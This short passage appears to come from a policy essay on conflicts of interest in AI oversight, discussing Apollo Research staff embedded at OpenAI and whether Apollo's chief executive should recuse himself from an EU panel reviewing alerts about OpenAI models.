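A similar real case could soon arise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is on the EU panel. Even if OpenAI paid Apollo nothing, Apollo would depend on it for access, so Hobbhahn should stand aside if the panel considers an alert about an OpenAI model during the pilot. The panel could still use what Apollo publishes. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly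 explain the conditions and limits of its work, so panel members could see what Apollo's staff had been unable to examine.
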